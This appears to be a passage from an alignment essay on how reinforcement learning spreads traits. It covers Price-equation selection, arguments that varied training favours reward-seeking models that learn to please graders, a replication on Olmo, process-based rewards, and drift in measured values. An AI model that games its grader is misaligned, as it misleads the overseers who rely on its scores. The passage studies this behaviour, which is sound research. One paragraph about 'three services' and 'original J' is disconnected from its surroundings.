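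*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to describe how traits spread during training. Suppose half of a model's attempts show a trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.4. If training reweights attempts in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, whether or not the trait caused the higher reward. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, an internal feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training strengthened or weakened the feature, but the size of the change varied.

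Varied training may favour reward-seeking because pleasing the grader works in every task, while other strategies may work in only a few. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at first. This would make Grietzer's first requirement harder to meet, because varied training is also an obvious way to teach kindness that carries over to new situations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help researchers test such arguments.

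Reinforcement learning may not make every model more reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the findings of Højmark and colleagues with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not contradict the results for o3, but it is a reason not to assume they apply generally.

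One possible remedy is to reward the way a model reaches a result. The discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests either rewarding good outcomes only when they follow from principled reasoning, or scoring how well the model's whole process fits its written principles. Either method could stop training from favouring ruthless routes to good outcomes. But a grader still has to do the scoring, and a reward-seeking model can learn to get high scores from that grader too. Developers therefore also need tests like the one Højmark and colleagues used, in which the grader's criteria differ from what the developers want.

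### Is it still the target people wanted?

A theorem about an altered target doesn't show how much people lose when the target is altered. To measure that loss, a designer has to judge the new policy by the original J. In the example with three services, selling only one request in total brings the price of procedure to zero for the services still on offer, but it loses 3 as measured by the original J. Lovén and colleagues report both the lost work and the restored exactness, so readers can compare the two.

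The change can be harder to notice with moral values. Suppose a developer compares a truthful assistant, which never says anything false, with a candid one, which also volunteers unwelcome truths. Each starts with 1,000 users. The truthful assistant keeps 90 per cent of its users each month and the candid one keeps 60 per cent, so after five months they have about 590 and 78. A developer who selects values for how well they sustain themselves will choose truthfulness without candour, even though people may have wanted an assistant that told them unwelcome truths.

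Not every change is a distortion, since people may decide on reflection that they wanted less candour. Grietzer's fourth requirement allows for such changes by having experts judge whether each new measure captures the value better than the last. But experts who work with a model for a long time may adopt its version of the value. A developer can check for this by keeping a fixed set of early cases and asking people who have not worked with the model to judge them. If these judges consistently disagree with the new measure, the measure may have drifted from the original target.
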